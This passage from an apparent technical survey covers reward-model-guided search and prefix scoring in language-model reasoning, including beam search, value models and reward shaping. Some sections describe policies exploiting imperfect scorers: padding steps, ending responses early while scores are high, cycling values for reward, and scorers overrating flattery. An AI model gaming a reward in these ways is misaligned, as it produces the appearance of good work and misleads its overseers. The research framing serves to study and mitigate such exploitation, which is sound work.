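The usual procedure is step-level beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, run it as follows, with a budget of N candidates and a branching factor M:

1. The language model writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The process reward model scores each one.
3. The search keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores.
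4. The language model writes M next steps for each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and the search returns to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

The main alternative, best-of-N, uses the scorer only to choose among N finished solutions. With 16 candidates and ten steps, beam search uses 160 scores and makes ten rounds of cuts, while best-of-16 makes one choice. If one cut removes every prefix that was heading toward a correct solution, accurate scores later can't bring them back.

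Beam search scores only prefixes that end with a finished step, so it matches the unit the scorer was trained on, unlike token-level guidance by outcome reward models. But the scorer was trained on prefixes from ordinary sampling, and during search it scores prefixes that extend the ones it already selected in earlier rounds.

### The winner's score is usually too high

Beam search chooses among candidates by score at every step. Suppose several candidates are equally good, and each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The highest-scoring candidate is the one with the highest noise. On average, that noise is about 1.0 standard deviations above zero with 4 candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.3 with 64. If the true quality is 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 16 scores about 0.78 on average.

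An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. When the candidates are equally good, the search wastes only computation. When some are better and the noise is the same for all, the highest-scoring candidate is still more likely to be good than one picked at random. A larger pool improves the odds further if the share of good candidates stays constant. Selection does worse than a random pick only if the scorer tends to overrate bad prefixes, for instance by giving high scores to a certain kind of empty text, which a wider search then finds more of.

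Even noise that looks harmless can make a search fail when it has to choose correctly many times in a row. If each round has a 5% chance of removing the last good prefix, the search loses that prefix in 40% of ten-step solutions and 79% of thirty-step ones.

### Wider search, worse results

Snell and colleagues tested beam search on competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often ended up doing worse. Some searches produced repetitive steps with little information at the end of a solution, while others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

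On easy problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On harder problems, beam search was consistently better, though neither method made much progress on the hardest. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so more optimisation mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On hard problems, the language model rarely finds a correct solution by itself, so imperfect guidance still helps.

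They also tried lookahead search, which generates up to three more steps before scoring a candidate. It did worst for the same amount of compute, which they attribute partly to stronger exploitation of the scorer. But three steps of lookahead quadruple the compute per candidate, so a budget of 256 covers only 64 candidates. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the poor result came from exploitation and how much from having fewer candidates.

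Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. As scorers, they tested a value model trained to predict from any prefix whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model trained on step labels. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost compared with independent sampling, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the language model.

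| Scorer | Finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search lost at 32 solutions even though it used more computation, generating eight candidates per retained path at every step. It lost by even more on difficulty levels left out of training.

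These losses grew with difficulty, whereas Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped on harder problems. The two results use different measures. Under coverage, independent sampling gets credit for any correct solution, even one that no scorer could pick out, and both methods cover nearly everything on easy problems. Snell and colleagues counted only the system's final answer.

Yu and colleagues also looked for where the searches failed. They completed each prefix several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the search had valid prefixes available at some step but kept none of them.

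One of their remedies was to choose survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. The most random setting kept a valid prefix more often than strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on the full mathematics benchmark and 11.2 on unfamiliar hard problems. In that setting, a prefix with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one with a score of 0. Nearly random selection may do better here because the test only requires at least one valid prefix among eight survivors, which favours a varied set. The result doesn't show that random selection would produce more correct final answers.

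A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), gives each prefix a range of plausible scores and draws from that range when selecting, so uncertain prefixes sometimes survive. With 16 samples on grade-school problems, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for conventional guidance. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty by scoring the same prefix repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. It proves that the accumulated loss grows linearly for standard search and more slowly for search that accounts for uncertainty.

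### Is there a maximum useful width?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn the winner's bias into a limit on the size of the candidate pool. They assume one correct candidate, whose true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and noise with standard deviation σ. The largest useful pool is then approximately

n = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²).

If the gap equals the noise, the limit is between 2 and 3 candidates. The limit rises to about 8 when the gap is twice the noise and about 91 when it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

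The formula gives roughly the number of candidates at which the best wrong score catches up with the correct one. Search doesn't necessarily become harmful at that point, although Dalal and colleagues often say it does. With a gap of twice the noise and 16 candidates, twice the supposed limit, the correct candidate still has the top score about 60% of the time, while a random pick would find it 6% of the time. The model also assumes that every additional candidate is wrong, which the researchers present as a worst case.

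The experiment used 5,975 questions from ten subjects. It used two scorers, a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the language model that wrote it. At each step, a beam search of width 4 chose among 16 candidates.

| Language model | Perplexity, no search | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, no search | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
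| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The unit and the search were the same in both cases, so whether search helped depended on the scorer. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because the researchers inferred the useful widths from the accuracies instead of measuring Δ and σ. Width 4 was the widest they tried, so we don't know at what width a process reward model would start to fail. The drops with perplexity are also uncertain, because the standard errors at width 4 are about 3 points.

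Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the expected bias from the best score but haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score wouldn't change the ranking, and lowering only the top score would move a runner-up into first place, though its score is probably inflated too.

The correction in Joo and Klabjan (2026), *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, does change the ranking. Their theory covers the danger of repeated choices: a bad prefix wins whenever one of many bad candidates gets a lucky score while all the good ones stay below it, and the risk compounds over the steps. Their method, maximin search, assumes that similar prefixes share the same scoring error. It therefore keeps the set of prefixes that maximises

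(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set),

where each prefix also counts as fully similar to itself, and B reflects how large the errors may be. Suppose two near-identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.89, an unrelated one scores 0.80, and the search can keep two. With B = 0.3, the near-identical pair is worth 1.79 − 0.3 · √4 = 1.19. The first prefix and the unrelated one are worth 1.70 − 0.3 · √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps those. If the scorer has overrated the first prefix and its near-copy, one alternative survives.

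On 500 competition problems, maximin search improved on ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points across two language models and two budgets. Joo and Klabjan report an average relative gain of 17–35%, but this figure depends heavily on two sets of only 30 problems each. On one of these sets, a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a relative gain of about 100%.

They also added artificial noise to the scores for 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, accuracy fell by 12.7% of its original value with ordinary beam search and by 1.4% with maximin search. This is evidence that maximin search tolerates random errors, but the noise was independent for each score, while the penalty is designed for errors that similar prefixes share.

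### Scoring a step before it is finished

Cheshmi and colleagues' early rejection method changes the unit because it drops weak candidates after only 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step. They report that a partial step's score correlates with the finished step's score at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. They claim that the method cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without losing accuracy.

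Their guarantee bounds the chance of rejecting the best of N candidates by

(N − 1) · e^(−Δ² / 4σ²),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any other's, and σ is the size of the noise. With 16 candidates, the bound is 0.2% if the gap is six times the noise and 27% if it is four times. At three times the noise it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

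The bound holds only if the noise is independent between candidates and the expected partial scores rank the candidates in the same order as their expected final scores. The second condition assumes that a scorer trained on finished steps ranks unfinished ones correctly, which is the open question. The bound also doesn't include the number of tokens, so the claim that the risk falls exponentially with length requires the gap to grow relative to the noise as the step gets longer.

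The accuracies on 500 competition problems don't fully support the claim of no loss:

| Language model | Candidates | Finished step | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.1% |

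Scoring after 32 tokens lowered accuracy in every row. With Llama and 4 candidates, it cut computation to a third but lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. With 64 candidates, it saved only 6% of the computation and still lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The losses almost disappeared at 128 tokens, perhaps partly because many steps are complete by then.

Qwen did better when the search rejected weak candidates after 64 or 128 tokens than when it scored finished steps. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that early rejection frees space for exploration, but both versions of the search keep the same number of candidates per round, so the gain remains unexplained.

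### Consulting the scorer less often

If repeated selection does damage, fewer checks should help. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) test this in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* with variable-granularity search, which scores partial solutions once every g steps. Between checks, each surviving prefix continues for g − 1 steps before branching again. With g = 1 this is ordinary beam search, and as g approaches the length of the solution it becomes more like best-of-N.

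Chen and colleagues had noticed that scores often barely move, with more than half of the changes over two steps smaller than 1% of the score range. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong mathematical model, did best with checks every few steps once the budget was large enough, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B needed a check at every step on most problems. Frequent checks also worked better on harder problems within one benchmark, but sparse checks tended to work better on the still harder AIME competition problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helps more on AIME, or that the scorer is less reliable there.

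Choosing g on a separate set of problems gave these accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Check at every step | Chosen interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% |

Search with the chosen intervals also used only 51% to 59% as much computation as beam search. But the researchers set the interval separately for each difficulty level, using the benchmark's own labels. A user with a new problem would have to estimate its difficulty first.

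*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the external reward model only to choose among finished responses. The search prunes prefixes by the language model's own probabilities and discards tokens that are too unlikely. This removes the mismatch of units, but the search can now discard the best response if the language model gives its opening a low probability.

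The guarantee requires a condition called prefix competitiveness: at every length t, the best response's prefix must have a higher average log-probability per token than any other prefix, by at least a fixed margin κ. In one constructed case where this condition fails, a search that keeps one prefix loses the best response at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

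The condition is very demanding. If two prefixes differ only in their last token, the correct token must be at least e^(κt) times as likely as the other. Even with κ = 0.01, that is a factor of about 22,000 at the thousandth token. The correct token must also be the most likely one at every position, so always taking the most probable token would find the best response without beam search or a reward model. He and colleagues assume that the search has no direct access to these probabilities, so it must still estimate them by sampling.

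Errors in the final choice also remain. The bound on the loss includes the term 2√(C · ε²), where ε is the reward model's typical error and C is one divided by the probability of the best response. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.8 and ε is 0.01, the term is about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 tokens it is above 5, so the bound is uninformative. More search doesn't reduce this term, and He and colleagues prove that some problems produce a loss of this order. In their main experiments, which use a simulated language model, the method did best on hard problems and long responses.

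### How much of the harm comes from the unit?

In ordinary step-level search, most of the harm seems to come from optimising an imperfect score, since the scorer is scoring the same unit it was trained on. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, using one language model and one process reward model on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Choosing among eight finished solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, and beam search gave 71.8% or 71.9%, depending on how it used the scores. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though beam search generated considerably more text.

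At least one of the eight finished solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems. Accuracy was about 7 points lower than this when the scorer scored only complete solutions, and less than one point lower still when it scored partial ones. The smaller difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of scoring partial solutions, because the two methods also differ in the number of selections and in computation.

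Scores became less informative further from the end of a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues attribute the decline to poor credit assignment, but even a perfect scorer would show some decline, because a half-written solution can still turn out right or wrong.

The unit matters more when queries fall inside a step. With the same scorer and selection rule, early rejection after 32 tokens lowered performance on the competition problems by about 3 to 8 points. Yu and colleagues also found evidence that complete text is easier to judge. They finished each prefix once and scored the result with the same value model. Selecting by that score alone kept a valid prefix 1.7 to 6.0 points more often than scoring the prefix itself, even though a single continuation is a noisy sample of what could follow.

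Training a scorer on step labels doesn't guarantee that it will rank prefixes well. In the beam-search tests of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a value model trained only on final outcomes remained competitive. A process reward model trained on pseudo-labels did substantially worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations per prefix.

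## How can a reward model be trained so that its score for a partial output means something?

Prefix scores can be meaningful if the training loss includes prefixes, but developers first have to choose what the scores should measure. The main options are:

- the expected result, which is the average final score when a stated policy finishes the response
- the best result, which is the final score of the best possible continuation
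- correctness so far, which is whether the text up to that point is free of mistakes.

Ranking prefixes by expected score can give a different order from ranking them by best score. Suppose a language model completes an ambitious opening many times, and the finished output scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, but the best score is 0.9. The table compares this opening with two others.

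| Prefix | Expected result | Best result | Free of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious opening | 0.18 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Routine opening that always ends at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Opening with a slip, ending at 0.8 three times in four and at 0 otherwise | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |

A prefix's score should estimate the expected final result if the same model will finish it without help. The score should estimate the best reachable result if a search can find the good continuation, and whether the prefix is correct so far if someone is looking for the mistake.

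### Learning the expected result from final labels

Developers can train a reward model to predict the expected result by giving every prefix the final result of its response as a target and penalising squared errors. Suppose a prefix occurs in ten solutions, of which seven reach the right answer (target 1) and three don't (target 0). A score of v then gives a total squared error of 7(1 − v)² + 3v², which is lowest at v = 0.7. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves that, in general, the best score for a prefix is the share of its solutions that end correctly.

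What a prefix's score estimates depends on the loss. For the ambitious opening, squared error leads to the mean, 0.18, but absolute error would lead to the median, 0.1. PARGS also gives prefixes the labels of their responses, but its Bradley-Terry loss doesn't generally produce expected rewards. Long prefixes rarely repeat in real data, so the network usually has only one label for each and must generalise from similar prefixes.

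Some of the earliest solution verifiers worked this way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained language models to predict after every token whether a solution would reach the right answer. They used squared error and called the verifier a token-level value function. It is the narrower kind of outcome reward model, so querying it partway through a solution matches its training.

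Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that made a single prediction after the last token. It soon began to overfit, while the token-level verifier learned more slowly but became better at choosing among complete solutions. They suggest that predicting at every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-prediction verifier performed about as well as the token-level one, so the main benefit of the prefix labels may have been to reduce overfitting.

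Yu and colleagues used prefix scores to guide a beam search in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Their model solved 78.7% of puzzles with 20 candidates per step, compared with 11% when it always took the most probable token and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 solutions. The 78.7% is the result for the best of several beam widths. The game also suits scoring by expected results particularly well, because a step such as 6 + 8 = 14 can be correct and still leave numbers that cannot make 24.

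A clear meaning doesn't guarantee accurate scores, as the failed searches that Yu, Li and Wang ran with such a value model show.

### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Preference data contain comparisons, with no final result to copy onto the prefixes. Nikulkov, at Meta, addresses this with temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), which uses the reward model's own score for the complete response as the target. The Bradley-Terry loss still trains the final score, and two additional terms train the earlier ones. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K is the final score, the terms are

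- lookahead: the sum over k of (r_k − r_K)²
- smoothness: the sum over k of (r_k − r_(k+1))².

Both terms treat the later score as a fixed target, so they directly adjust only the earlier one. For each response, the loss adds 0.01 times the lookahead term and 0.1 times the smoothness term.

The four-token response described earlier could have prefix scores of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, or of −5, 8, 1 and 3, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The additional terms increase the loss by about 0.2 for the first set of scores and about 23 for the second.

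For this response alone, the additional terms would be lowest if every prefix scored 3. But similar prefixes lead to different final scores in other responses, so the best score for a prefix is an average of the final scores. Nikulkov proves that minimising each term with its targets fixed gives the expected final score. The terms correspond to two standard ways of training a value function, from the final return and from the estimate one step later.

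The expectation is of the reward model's score for the finished answer, which can differ from the labeller's. If the model overrates flattery in finished answers, it will also overrate openings that tend to lead to flattery.

The main test measured how often a model scored the preferred response higher, either at the midpoint of each response or at the end. The comparisons came from the Skywork preference dataset. The table includes an implicit reward model trained with DPO.

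| Base model | Standard, midpoint | TCRM, midpoint | DPO, midpoint | Standard, end | TCRM, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 79.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
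| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

TCRM raised midpoint accuracy in every model and hardly changed accuracy on complete responses. The DPO model was more accurate at the midpoint for three of the smaller Qwen models, but it was 6 to 11 points less accurate than the standard model on complete responses.

The high midpoint figures are partly due to the dataset. A TCRM trained and tested on HH-RLHF reached only 66% accuracy at the midpoint, compared with 53% for a standard model. Its accuracy on full responses was about 73%, so scoring only the first half of each response lowered accuracy by only about 7 points.

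The two terms worked better together. With the Llama model and the usual weights, accuracy at the midpoint was 61% with smoothness alone, 78% with lookahead alone and 85% with both. Too much weight damages the final score. Lookahead alone at 100 times the usual weight reduced final accuracy to 73%. At ten times the usual weight, final accuracy was 88.3% with fixed targets and 90.8% without, which contradicts Nikulkov's claim that fixing the targets limits this damage. At the usual weight, fixing the targets made almost no difference.

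For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter TCRM on mathematical solutions with labels for final answers only. It found the first wrong step with an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for an implicit model trained on the same underlying data. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels reached 78.3. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 73.5, so size doesn't explain most of the gap, but that family also starts from language models specialised in mathematics, which may explain part of it. A TCRM trained on the general preference data scored 23.7, so the subject of the training data also matters.

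### Using the same model as a value function

A TCRM can both score responses for PPO and replace PPO's separate value function. Using one frozen model for both jobs cut peak memory per processor by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and time per training step by 19%, from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Another version, which trained a small add-on to the frozen model, reduced memory by as much but did not reduce the time per step.

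Gemini 3 Pro picked responses from the policy trained with the add-on 33.7% of the time and responses from the ordinary PPO policy 34.3% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence of equal quality for the frozen version, which saved the most, comes from a separate reward model's scores.

These runs are a mild test of the prefix scores because, with Nikulkov's settings, PPO only subtracts the value from the final reward as a baseline. An inaccurate baseline makes the updates noisier, but it doesn't favour the wrong tokens on average. A decoder that chooses tokens by their prefix scores can favour the wrong tokens when those scores are inaccurate.

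Nikulkov also checked whether the scores are expectations. If they were, the remaining change in score would be uncorrelated with the current score. But the two were positively correlated, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further. The scores are therefore not extreme enough and don't reflect all the information in the prefix.

The prediction error shrank as the prefix grew, but some remained just before the end marker, because a response can still add something right or wrong until it stops. Early scores were also too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts show this pattern when sorted by outcome, so it is not evidence of a fault.

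### Scoring a prefix by its best ending

A reward model trained to predict the expected reward of a prefix can steer a decoder away from the best response. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prefixes. The language model's completions of prefix A receive a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and its completions of prefix B always receive 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the reward model scores B higher, although only A can lead to the best response.

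Their method, FaRMA, aims for a score that satisfies

V(prefix) = the highest V(prefix + next token) over all possible next tokens.

Applying this rule repeatedly until the response ends gives a prefix the reward of its best ending, so A scores 6 and B scores 4. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a squared penalty for breaking the rule on prefixes. The network scores every possible next token at once, because finding the maximum would otherwise require a separate run for each token.

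Whether A or B is better depends on how the response will be finished. B is better on average if the language model will finish it unguided, but A is better if later guidance can reliably avoid the bad ending. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift falls between these two cases. With a penalty weight β of 1, the optimal value V* is 5.3 for A and 4 for B.

Rashid and colleagues measured rewards with a separate model that scores full responses, using 100 prompts for summaries and 50 for dialogue. In this table, controlled decoding is an earlier method that learns the expected reward under the frozen language model.

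| Method | Summaries: reward | Summaries: minutes | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling without guidance | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

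FaRMA clearly saves time, needing about 107 model calls per summary compared with about 657 for ARGS. Its lead in reward is convincing on summaries but within the margin of error on dialogue, where another guided method, CARDS, reached a reward of 1.92 in 20 minutes. FaRMA also differs from controlled decoding in its architecture and training data, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from aiming for the best ending.

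The theorem behind the method guarantees only that a prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. This allows ties, which could be common. For example, a response that begins "The capital of Italy is Paris" can continue "no, that is wrong, it is Rome". If the reward model rates corrected answers almost as highly as answers that were right from the start, the ideal scores for good and bad openings barely differ, and the decoder has to rely on the language model's probabilities.

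Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. Most possible next tokens never follow a given prefix in the training data, so their scores are guesses. If one guess is much too high, the rule copies it into the prefix's score.

### Finding mistakes without step labels

Outcome labels can also help to locate mistakes. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) use a verifier that predicts the final result after every step, and mark a step as wrong if it cuts the score by at least half. They tested this on equations whose two sides don't match and report an F1 of 0.88.

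A fall in the expected result is only a rough sign of a mistake. A correct step towards a dead end lowers the expected result, while a slip that the model usually corrects may hardly change it. Under the relative threshold, a fall from 0.10 to 0.04 also counts as a mistake, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to train a scorer to judge whether a prefix is correct. They call a prefix wrong once it contains a mistake, so a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes is wrong. The scorer gives each prefix t a probability p_t of containing a mistake. Training combines these into a single probability for the whole solution and compares it with the final-answer label.

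Taking the highest p_t would match the definition, but when the researchers tried it, the scorer learned to judge only complete solutions. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so its score is enough to predict the label, and the earlier scores became uninformative. The researchers therefore use a weighted average:

P(wrong) = sum of w_t · p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t / α) / (sum of e^(p_j / α) over all prefixes j).

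Suppose a solution of four steps has its first mistake in step three. With α = 1, different prefix scores give these losses:

| Prefix scores | P(wrong) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The earlier the scorer flags this incorrect solution, the lower the loss, and the loss on this solution alone would be lowest if the scorer flagged every prefix. Correct solutions prevent this, because they often open with similar steps and training penalises any flag on them. Ideally, the scorer then starts flagging where the text stops resembling the start of a correct solution, which is at the first mistake.

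Jia and colleagues prove that this training recovers the true prefix labels if α is small enough, the data is unlimited, and there is a bound on how much more often a correct prefix appears in wrong solutions than in correct ones. Their main experiments set α to 1, which may be too large for the proof to apply. At that value, the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the combination is close to an ordinary average.

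On ProcessBench, the method averaged an F1 of 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter language model, compared with 30.9 for the best alternative without human step labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.2 and 38.1. The larger version did best on the two easier sets of problems but not on the two harder ones. When it chose among complete solutions, its average accuracy was 55.2%, one point above the best alternative.

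Final answers are imperfect labels because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In a further test, the researchers avoided this problem by using human step labels to mark whether each solution contained any mistake, while hiding where the mistakes were. With α = 0.2, the scorer performed nearly as well as one trained on all the step labels. A whole-solution label may therefore be enough to locate mistakes if it records whether the reasoning is correct.

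### Learning how reliable a score is

Two prefixes can have the same score even when one score is more reliable. One reason is sampling noise in the labels when each label is K/N, the share of a prefix's N sampled continuations that end correctly. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, K/N has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, but ordinary training treats it as the exact target.

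*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* presents BetaPRM, which predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ for each prefix. Together these define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is, with standard deviation

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

A score of 0.7 has a σ of 0.20 if κ is 4, and 0.06 if κ is 50. Training maximises the probability of the observed count K, so an inaccurate prediction is penalised more when its confidence, κ, is high. An additional penalty, proportional to |μ − K/N| · κ, further discourages high confidence where μ differs from the observed rate K/N.

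The researchers used BetaPRM to choose among 16 answers to problems from four visual mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than an ordinary process reward model's, depending on the base model. The selection rule also penalised steps with a large σ, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better scores from the effect of the penalty. The two kinds of model were about equally good at finding wrong steps.

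The reliability estimate can also determine when to stop sampling. The procedure generates answers in batches and stops when the top-scoring answer's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds every other answer's score plus its own margin. Otherwise, it returns to a weak or uncertain step in another high-scoring answer and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 answers, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. An ordinary process reward model with √(μ(1 − μ)) as its uncertainty was less accurate in all eight comparisons.

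However, the loss includes only prefixes from the training data, so it doesn't ensure that κ will be low for unfamiliar text, which a policy trained on these scores may learn to write.

### Rewarding changes in value

Prefix values can also provide step rewards that don't encourage padding. Suppose a response has a value of 0.5 before its first step and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 after its three steps. If each step's reward is the change in value, the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. This total equals the final value minus the starting value, so it stays at 0.4 whether the policy merges the steps into one or splits them into twenty.

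When the reward is the change in value, an extra step that leaves the value at 0.9 adds nothing, whereas summing the values themselves would add another 0.9. The Delta rule of Gao, Xu and colleagues also rewards differences. The intermediate values cancel as they do in potential shaping, but the final value remains and determines which response gets the highest total reward.

The cancellation works only if training counts all later changes in full. If an algorithm ignores negative changes, the example earns 0.5, and the policy can increase its reward by repeatedly lowering and restoring the value. If it averages the changes over steps, merging the three steps into one raises the average from 0.13 to 0.4.

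*PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to translation with written reasoning. The value of a prefix is the log-probability that a frozen language model assigns to a reference translation, given the source text and the reasoning so far. The reward for each step is the change in this value, divided evenly among the step's tokens. If a step of 12 tokens raises the value by 1.2, each token gets 0.1. Giving every token the full 1.2 would favour long steps. The policy also receives a reward for its final translation. On average, the method beat other specialised translation systems.

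As printed, the algorithm has a flaw in its baseline. For each token, it takes the reward still to come and subtracts the average total reward of a group of responses. Suppose the responses receive on average 0.5 for the reasoning and then 1 for the translation. When an average response begins its translation, its remaining reward is 1, but the algorithm subtracts 1.5 and so makes the translation less likely. Subtracting the average reward still to come at that point would avoid this.

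### Exploits that remain

Rewarding changes in value doesn't correct an error in the final value. If the scorer gives a wrong answer 0.9, that answer earns the same 0.4 as a right answer scored 0.9. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved as their verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then declined. They attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Where an automatic check is available, it can replace the final value with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The answer in the example would then earn a total of 0.5 if right or −0.5 if wrong, and errors in the intermediate values would only move credit between steps.

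A policy can also end a response early, while the predicted score is high, as some policies trained on step scores did. In the example, a response that ends after the first step keeps a gain of 0.2 unless the scorer lowers the value at the end marker. Training therefore needs either examples of responses that stop too early or a separate check that the work is complete.

Expected results also become outdated as the policy changes. If training raises the success rate of the ambitious opening from one in ten to nine in ten, its expected result rises from 0.18 to 0.82. A frozen scorer would still return 0.18, so a search would keep choosing the routine opening, which scores 0.5. Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable if it counts all later changes in the score and checks the final answer, because the outdated values then cancel out of the total, though they can still slow learning. By definition,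 the best result and correctness so far don't depend on the policy, but a learned scorer can still misjudge the new kinds of text that the policy writes.

Nikulkov tested TCRM on data unlike its training set. A model trained on the Skywork comparisons had a midpoint accuracy of 85% on that dataset and 58% on HH-RLHF. Its final accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 92% to 63%, so changing the dataset affected prefix scores about as much as final scores. Part of the drop is because HH-RLHF preferences are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. Updating the reward model along with the policy, as PRIME does, reduces the problem of unfamiliar data but requires new outcome labels throughout training.

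## Is a finer unit of reward better than a coarser one?

Rewarding smaller units often works better than giving a single score at the end of a response, but tokens are rarely the best unit. In the few experiments that compare several units on the same task, rewarding sentences, steps or turns usually worked better than rewarding whole responses or single tokens.

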